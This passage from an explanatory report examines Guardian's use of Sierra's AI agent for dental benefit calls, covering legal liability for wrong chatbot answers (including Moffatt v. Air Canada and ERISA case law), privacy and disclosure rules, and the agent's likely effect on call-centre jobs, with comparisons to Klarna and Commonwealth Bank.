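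The Sierra agreement could nevertheless make that fix cheaper. To answer a question about a crown, Sierra's agent needs a tool that looks up the plan's limits and the patient's treatment history. Once that tool is built, Guardian will have in one place most of what 271 replies have tended to leave out. With the right security, it could then send the same data directly to an office's software and keep the phone for unusual cases.

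Routine checks will probably move gradually to data exchange, with AI phone calls covering the rest for several years. How fast this happens at Guardian may depend partly on its contract with Sierra. If Guardian pays Sierra for each resolved call, Sierra loses income whenever an office gets its answer electronically, unless Guardian pays for those answers too.

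## The Air Canada chatbot ruling and liability for wrong answers about benefits

If Guardian's agent gives a wrong answer, a patient or a dentist may face an unexpected bill. As of June 2026, no US court appeared to have decided whether a company is liable for false commercial statements its chatbot makes to customers, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). The best-known decision comes from Canada and concerns a plane ticket. US rulings on wrong answers that insurers gave in ordinary benefit verification calls are a better guide to Guardian's position.

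### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, a discount for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue date, according to Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. The reply linked to a page where the airline said it did not give the discount after travel.

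Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for the discount within a week. Air Canada refused. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out the link. Moffatt then took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He considered the chatbot simply part of the airline's website and held the airline responsible for everything on the site.

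Rivers treated the case as negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly making a false statement that someone reasonably relies on and loses money as a result. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it because customers should not have to check one part of a website against another. Rivers also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare.

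The tribunal awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. The fares and taxes listed in the decision add up to a difference of $670.88, so two addition errors seem to have reduced Moffatt's award by $20.

The decision has no binding force in the US, and Business Law Today noted that it did not come from a court. In a post to a legal mailing list titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a "low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. Air Canada also defended itself badly and didn't explain its main argument. It relied on contract terms without giving the tribunal a copy, whereas an insurer would produce the plan document.

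Still, other authorities have rejected the idea that a chatbot is a third party. A German appeals court, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, held a medical practice responsible after its chatbot falsely described two doctors as specialists, although DLA Piper notes that the case may go to a higher court. In 2025 California enacted AB 316, which bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute that the AI caused the harm or that they could have foreseen it.

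Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues that the law should treat AI agents like a company's human agents. That would not settle whether an insurer is liable for an AI agent's wrong answers, because US law often protects insurers from claims over what their human employees say on the phone.

### Why a phone call does not change the plan

Most of that protection comes from the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), which governs most benefit plans offered by private employers but not insurance that people buy for themselves. Under ERISA, members can sue for the benefits their plan provides, but they are not usually entitled to more because a phone agent overstated those benefits.

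Suppose Sierra's agent tells a dental office that a plan will pay half the cost of a crown. The dentist fits the crown, and Guardian then denies the claim because the same tooth was crowned three years ago. Guardian's *Disclosures*, a page on its dental website, describes the plan documents as "the final arbiter of coverage". If those documents allow a replacement only after five years, the patient in the earlier example owes $1,200 instead of $625.

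The denial can also cost the patient a discount. Guardian warns in the Santa Clara guide that some states let network dentists charge full price for services the plan does not cover.

A case against Cigna shows why courts are reluctant to treat a verification call as a contract. Sure Haven, a drug treatment centre outside Cigna's network, phoned before treating patients and was told what percentage their plans would pay. Cigna later concluded that the centre was not collecting the share of the bills that the plans required patients to pay, and refused to pay more than $8.6 million in claims for 106 patients.

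*Bristol SL Holdings, Inc. v. Cigna Health and Life Insurance Company* (Bress, 2024) held that ERISA blocked the claims for breach of contract and promissory estoppel (a claim to enforce a promise that someone relied on). Bress reasoned that if every call created a contract, insurers would have to pay even when they later learned something that ruled out payment under the plan. The same reasoning fits dental benefits, since a patient's remaining maximum can change after the call.

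### When a dentist can sue over a wrong answer

In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the same federal appeals court, allowed a different kind of claim. La Peer Surgery Center, which was outside Aetna's network, had phoned Aetna before operating on a patient covered by an employer's plan. According to the lawsuit, Aetna said the plan would pay a rate based on typical charges in the area, not the lower Medicare rate. The plan then paid the Medicare rate, about 5% of the bill.

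A company that had acquired La Peer's claim sued Aetna and the employer, WSP. Berzon (2026) wrote for the court in *Healthcare Ally Management of California, LLC v. WSP USA, Inc* that ERISA did not block the negligent misrepresentation claim, because it concerned what Aetna said on the phone rather than what the plan owed the patient. The court did block the promissory estoppel claim, following the Cigna case. In the nine western states the court covers, a verification call therefore can't bind an ERISA plan to pay an out-of-network provider, but the provider may be able to recover losses caused by a careless answer.

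Berzon gave a practical reason for the distinction. If providers had no remedy, administrators could carelessly misinform them without consequences, and providers might respond by asking patients to pay up front. A dental office that no longer trusted Guardian's phone line could do the same.

Three other federal appeals courts also allow such claims, according to Mayer Brown's *Ninth Circuit Holds ERISA Does Not Preempt Negligent Misrepresentation Claim* (2026). As recently as December 2025, the Ninth Circuit had blocked a very similar claim against UnitedHealthcare, though in an unpublished ruling, which does not bind later panels.

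The company is allowed to sue, but Berzon wrote that it was "far from obvious" that its claim against Aetna could succeed. The company has to prove what La Peer asked, what Aetna answered and what La Peer already knew. Under California law, it must also show that Aetna had no reasonable ground for believing its answer and intended La Peer to rely on it.

The "reasonable ground" test could be awkward to apply to an AI agent. A court would presumably ask whether Guardian had good reason to trust the agent, so the agent's test results would be important evidence. Guardian would be in a weak position if its own records showed the earlier crown and the agent ignored it, but a much stronger one if the patient had received that crown under another insurer's plan and Guardian had no record of it.

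Dentists in Guardian's network have a contract with the insurer and can sue if it pays less than the contract requires. That may not help with the crown, because a network contract is unlikely to promise payment for treatment that a patient's plan excludes.

### When a human employee makes the mistake

Patients have a different route, as a case involving a human employee shows. In 2005 Deborah Kenseth phoned her insurer, Dean Health Plan, before stomach surgery, and an employee told her the plan would cover it apart from a $300 co-payment. The day after the operation, Dean refused to pay because the surgery treated complications from an earlier weight-loss operation, and the plan excluded services related to weight-loss surgery. Kenseth received a bill for $77,974.

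The employee did not ask about earlier surgery, and Kenseth did not mention it. A dental call can go wrong the same way if the agent never asks which tooth needs the crown.

Kenseth could not force Dean to honour the employee's answer, but the Seventh Circuit let her pursue a claim for breach of fiduciary duty, the duty to act in the interests of the plan's members. In *Kenseth v. Dean Health Plan, Inc*, Rovner (2013) explained that one employee's careless mistake does not breach this duty, but an insurer may breach it by failing to train employees properly, to warn callers that they cannot rely on the answers, or to tell them how to get an answer they can rely on.

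Nobody knows how a court would apply this distinction to software. If the agent mishears "thirty" as "thirteen" on one call, Guardian could compare that to an employee's slip. If the agent never mentions replacement limits because Guardian's written procedure leaves them out, the fault looks more like bad training. Because the same agent answers every call, a patient may find it easier to argue that a mistake came from how Guardian set up and tested it.

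Two things would still weaken the patient's case. Kenseth made the call herself, but a dental patient usually hears the answer from the dentist's office, which may have written it down wrong. Guardian's duty to the patient also depends on its role in the plan.

Even a patient who wins may not receive money. Rovner relied on a 2011 Supreme Court decision to hold that Kenseth could seek compensation. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee, has since held that members can't recover this kind of payment under the relevant part of ERISA. In August 2026 the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* (2026) argued that the Sixth Circuit was wrong, but advised the Supreme Court not to take that case, which concerned an unusual retirement plan for senior employees.

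The patient would also have to show that the wrong answer caused the loss. With the right answer, Kenseth might have postponed her surgery, found a cheaper hospital or tried other treatments, but a patient who needed a crown immediately might have paid the full $1,200 anyway. The $575 difference is a real loss only if the patient could have avoided some of the cost, for example by waiting until the replacement limit expired or choosing a cheaper repair.

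### What the "no guarantee" warning does

The warning at the end of a benefit call makes it harder for the caller to argue that relying on the answer was reasonable. Mayer Brown advises plan administrators to give out-of-network providers the relevant plan terms and warn them to make their own decision about coverage. Although a recording could prove a strong claim, the firm also recommends checking whether administrators record verification calls, because a recording could end a weak claim early.

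The warning is fairest when it covers things the insurer can't know yet, such as another dentist's unbilled work. It is less convincing as an excuse for misreading a fixed limit in the insurer's own records. The tribunal held Air Canada liable even though its chatbot had linked to the correct policy, but a spoken warning on every call would be clearer than a link.

A warning alone may not satisfy an insurer's duty to members either. Rovner wrote that Dean may also have had to tell Kenseth how to get an answer she could rely on. Guardian's predetermination, the written estimate described earlier, already gives members something close to such an answer for an expensive dental procedure. Guardian (2023) told members that it keeps an approved predetermination on file and later processes the claim automatically, without a second review, unless the patient's eligibility changes.

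The amount in a predetermination is still an estimate, but it is much firmer than an answer on the phone. Sierra's agent could therefore end a call about a crown by giving the warning and recommending a predetermination.

### Who would bear the cost

The cost falls first on the patient, or on the dentist if the patient refuses to pay. Whether either could recover it depends largely on why the answer was wrong. For the crown that Guardian refuses to replace, the likely results are:

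| Why the office believed the plan would pay | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Guardian had no record of the earlier crown | The patient or dentist bears the cost, because the agent's answer matched the records |
| The agent answered correctly, but the office wrote it down wrongly | The patient and the office settle it between themselves |
| The agent misheard the tooth number on one call | An out-of-network dentist might recover from Guardian, but the patient would struggle to |
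| The agent left replacement limits out of every answer | Guardian faces the strongest claims, from both patients and dentists |

Few people would hire a lawyer over $575. The US cases above involved surgery or millions of dollars in treatment. Patients can appeal to the insurer first, and Guardian could pay when a recording shows that its agent was wrong. Kenseth claimed that Dean had a policy of paying when its employees made mistakes. A fault that affected thousands of calls would be harder to settle quietly, because many small losses could justify one large lawsuit.

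Employers can also be sued over wrong answers. The company that sued Aetna also sued WSP, the patient's employer, over an answer that only Aetna gave. Santa Clara University funds its own plan, and under Guardian's guide the university is "solely responsible and liable for the benefits". Mayer Brown advises employers to monitor how administrators answer verification calls, so Guardian's customers have good reason to ask how Guardian tests the Sierra agent.

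Sierra's share of the cost depends mainly on its undisclosed contract with Guardian. The blog post *Who Pays When Your AI Agent Signs the Wrong Check?* (Goryachev, 2026) cites an insurance industry report that standard vendor contracts limit damages to 12 months of fees. If Guardian paid Sierra a hypothetical $1 per call for a million calls a year, the limit would be $1 million, enough to cover about 1,700 losses of $575. The limit would matter little for occasional mistakes, but Guardian could have to pay most of the cost of a widespread one.

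A patient could try to sue Sierra directly, but would have to show that Sierra owed them a duty even though they were not its customer. In a California case, AB 316 would stop Sierra from arguing that the agent caused the harm autonomously, but it would not establish that duty.

### Privacy law and the regulators' bulletin

HIPAA, the law behind the 270/271 transaction, also protects patient information. Guardian can tell a dental office about a patient's benefits without the patient's permission, because the office needs the information to arrange payment. But Guardian must take reasonable steps to verify who is asking and disclose no more than the purpose requires. An AI agent could break HIPAA's privacy rules by telling an office about the benefits of someone who isn't its patient, but generally not by giving the right patient's office the wrong coverage percentage.

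A vendor that handles patient information for an insurer is a "business associate" under HIPAA, so Guardian needs a contract that limits what Sierra can do with the information. Sierra has its own legal duties to secure the data and report breaches to Guardian, and federal regulators can penalise it directly. If Sierra sends patients' details to another company for speech recognition, that company generally needs a similar contract. Patients can complain to the government about a violation but cannot sue under HIPAA itself.

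State regulators supervise insurers' use of AI more broadly. In December 2023 their national association, the NAIC, adopted a model bulletin that each state can choose to issue, and about half had done so by late 2025. The bulletin says insurers should have a written programme for managing AI risks, test their systems and supervise vendors, and that regulators can ask for evidence of this work.

The bulletin mainly explains how existing insurance laws, including those against unfair practices, apply to AI. It creates no new right for a patient who gets a wrong answer. New York, where Guardian is based, issued separate guidance in 2024 on underwriting and pricing, not phone service.

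### Telling callers they are speaking to AI

State laws on disclosing the use of AI vary, and some of the best-known rules on AI in healthcare cover treatment decisions rather than questions about benefits.

| Rule | Status | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Utah's AI disclosure law | In force since 2024, narrowed in 2025 | A business must disclose that it is using AI if a consumer clearly asks |
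| Maine's chatbot law | In force since 2025 | A business must tell consumers they are dealing with AI if they could reasonably mistake it for a person |
| California's AB 3030 | In force since 2025 | Healthcare providers that use AI to send patients clinical information must disclose it and explain how to reach a person |
| California's SB 1120 | In force since 2025 | A licensed professional, not AI, must decide whether care is medically necessary |
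| Bills in Congress to keep call-centre work in the US | Not law | Companies would have to disclose AI and transfer callers to a person on request |

The Utah and Maine laws protect consumers, so they fit a call from a member better than one from a dental office's billing employee. It is uncertain how far they apply to an insurer's benefit line. AB 3030 comes closest to giving people a right to reach a person, but it covers healthcare providers and exempts administrative matters such as billing. Federal rules on AI voices in phone calls mainly concern calls a company makes, not those it answers.

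SB 1120 illustrates the difference between answering a question and denying care. Laws of this kind reserve clinical judgements, such as deciding that a tooth doesn't need a crown, for professionals. An agent that reports a five-year replacement limit is only stating a term of the plan.

Guardian could avoid most of the uncertainty about disclosure by having the agent identify itself as AI at the start of every call and offer a transfer to an employee. The announcement would take a few seconds, but the transfers would cost more because Guardian would need enough employees to answer them.

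## Call-centre jobs at Guardian, Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

Neither Guardian nor Sierra has said how many employees will remain to take calls the AI agent transfers. Guardian's Michael Prestileo said only that staff would turn to harder cases, and Dina reports no job cuts. Prestileo's statement would be true whether all the staff stayed or half of them left and the rest took the difficult calls.

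Guardian was still hiring people for similar work nine months before the announcement. Its advertisement for a *Client Service Delivery Associate III*, which closed in February 2026, offered $21 an hour for answering questions about benefits, billing, eligibility and claim status. The advertisement lists members, employers, brokers and salespeople as callers, but not dental offices, so a different team or a contractor may answer the offices' calls.

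### Guardian's employees in India

A separate agreement involved a much larger staffing change. On 16 July 2026, HCLTech (2026) announced that it would acquire Guardian India, which supports Guardian's technology, operations and shared services. Nearly 2,000 employees would join a new HCLTech unit that works only for Guardian, under the same manager as before. HCLTech agreed to pay $10.5 million and expected to complete the purchase by 1 August, according to Outlook Business' *HCLTech acquires Guardian India for $10.5 million* (2026). Guardian India's revenue rose 20% in its last financial year, to about $60 million.

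At least some Guardian India employees have answered customers' calls. An undated Guardian India advertisement, *Associate- Customer Service*, sought ten people in Gurugram and Chennai to spend all their working time on calls or web chats. They would explain complicated plans to "participants", a word that fits a retirement plan at least as well as a dental one. The advertisement does not mention dental cover.

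HCLTech's announcement does not mention dental calls or Sierra either. It says the new unit will work on group benefits, the part of an insurer that usually handles employers' dental plans. Some of the transferred employees may therefore take dental calls, but no published evidence shows that they do, or that Guardian made one agreement because of the other.

In the two announcements of the changes, HCLTech listed lower costs among the expected results, while Guardian and Sierra spoke of faster answers.

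### How many people a million calls would occupy

The following estimate is an illustration, because Guardian has not published the length of its calls. Suppose a full-time employee is paid for 2,080 hours a year and spends 1,500 of them on calls. The rest goes on holidays, training, breaks and waiting for the next caller. Then:

workers needed = calls × minutes per call ÷ 60 ÷ 1,500

| Average length of a call | Hours a year for a million calls | Full-time workers | Workers' time saved if the agent finishes half the calls |
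|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 100,000 | 67 | 33 |
| 8 minutes | 133,000 | 89 | 44 |
| 10 minutes | 167,000 | 111 | 56 |

Even the highest estimate is only about 6% of the number of employees moving to HCLTech.

The saving could be smaller than the last column shows, because the agent will probably finish the easier calls. If the easier half take six minutes each and the harder half ten, the average is still eight minutes, but the agent would save only 50,000 hours, or the time of 33 workers instead of 44. If the million includes calls that Guardian's phone menu already answers, every figure in the table is too high.

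The saving depends heavily on where the employees work. At $21 an hour, an eight-minute call in the US costs about $3.90 in wages, including paid time when the employee is not on a call. Guardian India advertised salaries of 400,000 to 500,000 rupees a year, or roughly $4,200 to $5,200, which comes to less than 50 cents a call.

Suppose Sierra charged $1 for each resolved call and resolved half a million a year. If American employees had been taking those calls, Guardian would save about $1.4 million a year in wages after paying Sierra. If employees in India had been taking them, Guardian would pay Sierra more than it saved in wages. Employees cost more than their wages, and HCLTech presumably charges Guardian more than it pays its staff, so the real difference is smaller.

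Either way, the amounts are tiny compared with Guardian's 2025 operating income of $2.5 billion. That makes it more plausible that Guardian mainly wants faster answers, although an insurer that automates many kinds of call could save much more.

### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, was far more open about replacing human work. In February 2024 it said that a chatbot it had built with OpenAI was doing the work of 700 customer service agents, according to Fortune (2024). Like the 89 workers in the table, the 700 is a measure of work, not a count of people who lost their jobs.

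Klarna had outsourced its customer service, so most of the people affected worked for other companies. According to Customer Experience Dive, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, later said those companies moved the agents to other work and nobody lost a job. Klarna may not know what happened to all of its contractors' employees. If Guardian uses a contractor for dental calls, it too could reduce the work without laying off any of its own employees.

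Siemiatkowski said the chatbot could take over because customers often asked simple questions, such as whether they had paid. That question is more like whether a patient's cover is active than what a plan will pay for a replacement crown.

In May 2025 Klarna started hiring people for customer service again. Mousicos (2025) described this in *Klarna Reverses AI Customer Service Overhaul* as a reversal of its decision to replace them, but Siemiatkowski denied that Klarna was retreating from AI. He has since said that the company focused too much on cost and should offer a person to every customer who wants one.

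The new jobs differ from the old ones because Klarna recruits agents from among its customers, who can work for a while to earn extra money, much like Uber drivers. Siemiatkowski says customers are very satisfied with these agents, but Customer Experience Dive gives no satisfaction scores.

By November 2025, Siemiatkowski said the chatbot was doing the work of 853 agents, up from 700 at the start of the year, and had saved $60 million, according to GPA's *Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025). By his figures, the chatbot's workload grew by about a fifth in the same year that Klarna became known for bringing people back to give customers a human option.

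Klarna's total workforce has also shrunk, from about 7,000 in 2022 to about 3,000. It had already fallen to about 5,000 when Klarna adopted the business version of ChatGPT in 2023, according to Computer Weekly. The timing of about half the reduction therefore suggests that AI did not cause all of it, although Customer Experience Dive attributes the whole fall to AI.

A hiring freeze could account for much of the rest. Klarna stopped most hiring outside engineering in 2023, according to Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030*, and Siemiatkowski said employees stay for about five years on average. If a fifth of employees leave each year and the company replaces none of them, a workforce of 5,000 falls to 3,200 in two years. AI may have let Klarna manage without the people who left, but the company needed few layoffs to shrink its workforce.

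Siemiatkowski expects Klarna to have fewer than 2,000 employees by 2030. With the same turnover and no new hires, a Guardian team of 89 would shrink to 57 in two years without any layoffs.

### Commonwealth Bank

Commonwealth Bank of Australia tried to cut far fewer jobs, but a union challenged its figures. In July 2025 the bank said it would cut 45 customer service jobs because of a new AI voice bot. They were among 90 job cuts it announced, according to Campbell's *CBA backs down on AI-induced job cuts* (2025). The bank said it was automating simple queries to help customers faster, according to Cyber Daily's *CBA rolls back AI-related job cuts following union and worker backlash* (2025).

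The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*. Members of the Finance Sector Union said calls were rising. The union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* describes managers offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, because the bank would not be open about call volumes.

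In August the bank reversed the decision and apologised. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant. According to the union, management admitted that it had failed to consider that the increase in calls would last for months. The 45 employees could keep their jobs, move elsewhere in the bank or leave with a payment.

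Both sides could have been right about the calls. If the bot took 2,000 calls a week while other calls grew by more than that, employees would have answered fewer calls than they would have without the bot, but more than before.

The reduction the bank cited, 2,000 calls a week, also seems too small to justify cutting 45 jobs. It amounts to 104,000 calls a year. At eight minutes a call and 1,500 hours of call work per employee a year, that is the work of about nine people, or a fifth of the jobs cut. Each call would have to last 39 minutes to account for all 45. The bank may have had other reasons to expect less work, such as shorter calls.

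Guardian could make the same mistake if it counted only the calls its agent finished. It would also need to track, for at least a full year, how many calls still reach employees and how long those calls take. Many dental plans reset their annual maximums in January, so a quiet month later in the year could make the agent look more effective than it is.

The reversal saved those 45 jobs, out of about 2,400 in the bank's contact centres, but the bank has since made larger cuts. In September 2026 it announced 172 more redundancies in technology, and the union put the year's total at over 1,000, according to Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026). The bank said more than 500 people whose roles it cut that year had moved to other roles. If the two figures cover the same cuts, up to half of those affected stayed at the bank.

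It is unclear how many of these cuts were due to AI. Many were in technology, and the bank described the September changes as structural and operational. The union estimates that more than 10,000 Australian banking jobs disappeared in two years, many because of AI or moves overseas, according to The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026). The estimate does not separate the two causes. When the heads of the four largest banks faced a parliamentary hearing that November, the committee's chair, Ed Husic, criticised both causes.

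### What employment research has found

Some of the best evidence on AI in customer service concerns software that helps employees instead of replacing them. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer support agents who answered questions by text chat. The agents' company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies, which the agents could use or ignore. It did so gradually, so the researchers could compare agents who had the assistant with those who did not yet.

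The assistant helped human agents resolve 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced agents gained the most, and those with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as those with more than six months' experience who didn't. The most skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

If Guardian got the same 15% gain on the phone, about 77 people could do the work of 89, a saving of 12. An AI agent that finished half the calls would save the time of 44 people, nearly four times as many. Guardian could also do both by giving an AI assistant to the employees who take the remaining calls.

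In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, to compare employment in jobs where AI can do much of the work, including customer service, with employment in jobs less exposed to AI. Since late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs had fallen by 13% relative to the least exposed. Employment of older workers in the same jobs had held steady or grown.

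The researchers adjusted for changes that affected a whole company, so the result does not simply reflect struggling companies hiring fewer people of every kind. But AI phone agents can't explain much of the fall, because in August 2025 the best voice model still completed only 30% of the tasks in Sierra's benchmark. Chatbots, AI assistants or causes unrelated to AI are more likely explanations for the decline up to then.

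In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in Denmark to official records of their pay and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including customer support. The study found no significant change in pay or hours, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. The surveys ended in 2024, before AI agents could reliably handle a phone call, so the result is weak evidence about how such agents will affect workers.

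Payroll records are a better guide to AI's effect on jobs than counts of layoffs that companies attribute to AI. Those counts leave out jobs that companies stop filling, as Klarna did, and may leave out contractors who lose a client. They can also be too high, because a company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway.

### Replacement or reassignment

The case for reassignment is that employees may still have enough work. If dental offices now wait on hold because Guardian has too few people, the agent would first shorten waits without leaving any employee idle. Offices could also call more often if calling became easier. If the number of calls doubled and the agent finished half of them, employees would still have a million calls to answer, which may be as many as they have today.

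The agent also creates some work for employees, who would have to review samples of its calls, correct its mistakes and update its procedures when plans change. But these tasks need far fewer people than answering the calls did. Reviewing 300 calls at ten minutes each, for example, takes 50 hours.

AI agents could replace employees if there isn't enough harder work to go around. If the number of calls stays the same and the AI agent finishes half, Guardian could keep every employee busy on the remaining dental calls only by letting each call take twice as long. Some callers would benefit from a longer conversation, but few need sixteen minutes instead of eight.

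Guardian could move phone staff to other work, but someone who explains benefits can't immediately judge from an X-ray whether a tooth needs a crown. Moving them to calls about disability or life insurance would be easier, as long as Guardian does not automate those too. Its February advertisement asked for applicants who could move between functions, so Guardian may already train some phone staff for this.

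Guardian could keep its present employees, move some of them to harder calls and hire fewer new ones. Turnover makes this more likely than either mass layoffs or full reassignment. Prestileo's statement would then be accurate, but people who would otherwise have been hired would lose out. This would fit the American payroll study, in which employment fell among the youngest workers but not among older ones.

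Hiring fewer beginners could cause problems later. New employees can learn the plans by answering simple questions, but Sierra's agent would take most of those. Guardian would then have to train people for difficult calls without that practice, although *Generative AI at Work* suggests that an AI assistant could help beginners learn faster.

### Bills to keep call-centre work in the US

US senators Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, and Jim Justice, a Republican, introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act in July 2025 to discourage companies from moving call-centre jobs abroad. The bill, which has not become law, would require companies to notify the Department of Labor at least 120 days before moving a call centre overseas. The department would publish a list of companies that had made such a move, and those companies would lose access to new federal grants and guaranteed loans.

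These penalties would probably not affect the Sierra agreement, because giving calls to software does not move a call centre to another country. HCLTech's purchase of Guardian India does not move jobs abroad either, since its employees already work in India. The bill could even encourage some companies to use AI agents, because it would make overseas call centres less attractive without penalising automation.

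The bill's rules on individual calls would affect Guardian more. A company using AI on a call would have to tell the caller and, if asked, transfer the caller to a person in the US. If callers asked for a person on a tenth of Guardian's million calls a year, and each of those calls took eight minutes, Guardian would need about nine full-time employees in the US to answer them. It would need more at busy times, or if callers who got a wrong answer from the agent learned to ask for a person at the start.
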